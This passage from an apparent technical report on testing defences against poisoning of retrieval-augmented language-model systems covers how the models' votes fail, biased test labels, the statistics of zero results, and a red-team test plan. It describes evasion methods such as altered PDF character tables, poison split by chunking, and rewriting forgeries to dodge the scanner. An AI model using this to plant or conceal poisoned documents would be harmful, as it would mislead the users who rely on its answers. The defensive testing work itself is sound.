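|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.214 |
| HotpotQA | 0.251 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.558 |

With five retrieved passages, two poisoned ones are enough to invert the check on Natural Questions or HotpotQA, but MS-MARCO takes three. MS-MARCO's web snippets share much standard wording, so its genuine passages resemble one another more closely. This similarity doesn't explain everything, because HotpotQA's genuine passages are the least alike of the three, yet the check inverts later there than on Natural Questions. Mohanty and colleagues proposed a formula based on text similarity, but the prediction they made for MS-MARCO before measuring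 it was wrong. They withdrew the formula, so an operator who wants to use such a check has to measure its limit on their own corpus.

Past that limit, the second vote makes things worse, because the models disagree and the system discards the least trusted document, which is now likely to be genuine.

The next table shows results on Natural Questions as the number of reformatted poisoned texts in the top five increased. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means all three models gave the same answer to every question.

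| Poisoned texts in the top five | ASR | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most, at 0.96, when they were wrong on 99% of questions. They came from three companies, but they all read the same five passages, so the same poison misled them all. On some questions with mixed evidence, Claude gave the right answer or pointed out the contradiction, but the two smaller models outvoted it. RobustRAG avoids this by basing each vote on different passages.

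The first row is a baseline with no poison. The system still gave the attacker's answer to two of the 100 questions, and its second round of retrieval discarded a genuine document for 11.

#### Poison with a label on it

The test had a flaw that favoured the defence. Mohanty and colleagues labelled every planted document as poisoned in its source field, and the Retrieval Scorer gave that label a provenance score of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary documents from the corpus. This difference alone put the trust scores of ordinary documents 0.45 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.18 above those of planted ones.

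A real attacker would give their documents an ordinary label. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that using the test's label assumes the operator can already identify the attacker's documents, which is the defence's job. Since the later layers failed even with this help, correcting the flaw would probably make the defence's results worse. In a test where a defence succeeded, the same flaw could be the reason.

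### What a result of zero can show

If an attack never succeeds in a test, its true success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1%, a test with 200 questions would show no successes about 13% of the time.

The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a 95% range for a percentage, has a simple upper limit when there are no successes:

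upper limit = 3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If no attack succeeds in 200 trials, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 1.9%. With no successes, the limit is 16% for 20 trials, 3.7% for 100 and 0.4% for 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 765 trials without a success.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and in poisoning tests they often aren't. Suppose the company plants 40 documents and asks five questions about each. If the scanner stops a document, all five of its questions are safe together, so the 200 questions may tell the company little more than 40 would. With 40 trials the upper limit is 8.8%. In general, if each document serves m questions and c is the correlation between their results, then:

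effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 questions are worth about 67 independent ones, and the limit is 5.4%.

#### RAGShield's zero

None of the attacks in Patil's main comparison succeeded against RAGShield. The upper limit of 1.9% on the attack success rate is too low because it treats the 200 questions as independent, although the test used only 63 attack documents. Counting each document as one independent trial raises the limit to 5.7%. Documents written in the same way would probably pass or fail the checks together, which would raise it further.

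The weakness of the attacks matters more. Without any defence, they succeeded on only 8% to 13% of the questions, or between 16 and 26 of the 200. The other questions would have produced no successes whatever the defence did. RAGShield therefore prevented somewhere between 16 and 26 successes for each kind of attacker, and the formula gives these upper limits for the share of working attacks that it might let through:

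- 3.84 / (16 + 3.84) = 19%
- 3.84 / (26 + 3.84) = 13%

If RAGShield let through 19% of attacks that would otherwise work, an attack that succeeds on 97% of questions without a defense would still succeed on about 18%. The test can't rule out a failure rate that high, though it doesn't show one either. In a test of the same size, a 97% attack would have succeeded on 194 questions without the defense. If RAGShield had blocked all 194, the upper limit on the share it lets through would have been 1.9%.

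Very small tests are unreliable. When Mohanty and colleagues reran a ten-question pilot on identical inputs, the results changed by ten percentage points, which is equivalent to one question.

### A test plan for the nightly job

The company should run its test in a separate copy of the staging index that nobody can promote. Each planted document needs a false value that appears nowhere else, so that staff can search for it later. The values should be ones that would do little damage if they leaked. For example, a forged invoicing guide can give the number of an account the company owns, and a forged pump manual can give a pressure limit below the true one.

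Testers should keep a list of the planted documents, with their hashes and false values, in storage that the job cannot read. A document's label and folder name should not reveal that it is part of a test. The documents should arrive through routes an attacker would use, such as a supplier's upload page, an edit to the wiki or a customer ticket.

The company can then run the same 200 questions under different conditions.

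| Planted documents | Checks in use | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | False positive rate and accuracy on clean questions |
| All | None | ASR without a defence |
| All | All | Share stopped, share retrieved and ASR |
| All, admitted by hand | Question-time defences only | Whether later defences work when ingestion fails |
| Rewritten by an adaptive attacker | All | ASR against someone who knows the rules |

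Testers should start with the run without checks. If the attacks succeed on fewer than, say, 80% of the questions, the testers should improve them, perhaps by using a stronger model to write them, before measuring any defence. The run with documents admitted by hand would have revealed TriShieldRAG's problem straight away, because its later layers would have had to work without the Ingest Guard.

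#### Formats and held-out attacks

A forgery that the scanner catches on a web page may get through as a PDF with an altered character table, so the company should plant documents in every format the job accepts. Splitting 200 documents equally among five formats gives 40 of each. If none of the 40 PDFs succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate for PDFs is still 8.8%, so the company should use more documents in the formats that outsiders send most often. Testers should also put some of the poison deep inside long files, where chunking can split it, and ask each question in several wordings.

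The people who tune the scanner should not see all the attacks. They might work with Zou and colleagues' texts and simple planted instructions, while the testers hold back CorruptRAG, DenialRAG and something like Confundo for the final run. Once the company changes a threshold because of a held-out attack, that attack is no longer held out, and the next test needs a new one.

#### The adaptive round

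For this round, someone outside the team gets the scanner's rules and thresholds and a fixed number of attempts, perhaps 20 for each target question. The attack counts as successful if any attempt works. They should first try the easiest change, removing whatever feature the scanner flagged, since that alone defeated TriShieldRAG.

Before measuring the attack success rate (ASR), Mohanty and colleagues checked that every rewritten document scored below the Ingest Guard's threshold, and would have stopped the run if any had not. The company should record how many of its own rewritten documents get past the scanner, because a low ASR could otherwise mean only that the person playing the attacker hadn't yet found a way past it.

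#### Repeat runs

A test result applies only to the system as it was tested, so the company should repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes the language model, the extractor, the embedding model, the similarity formula, the chunk size, a threshold or the search settings. Search settings matter because large indexes save time by searching only the most promising part of the corpus, which can miss genuine passages that would contradict a forgery. At the fastest setting that Mohanty and colleagues tried, the search found only 72% of the passages that belonged in the top five, while a slower setting found 98%.

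Each repeat should use the same questions and documents as the run before, so that a change in the attack success rate (ASR) comes from the system rather than a different sample. Running every condition three times will show how much of the difference is chance variation in the model's answers.

#### Proof of removal

After the test, the company deletes the test index and checks that no test material has escaped. It runs the same checks as after deleting a real forgery, for every hash and false value on its list, and searches the quarantine and any logs that the job might index.

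The company must also delete the original files, including any forged manual left in a supplier's upload folder. It should repeat the search after the next ordinary job finishes, in case that job picked up one of those files.
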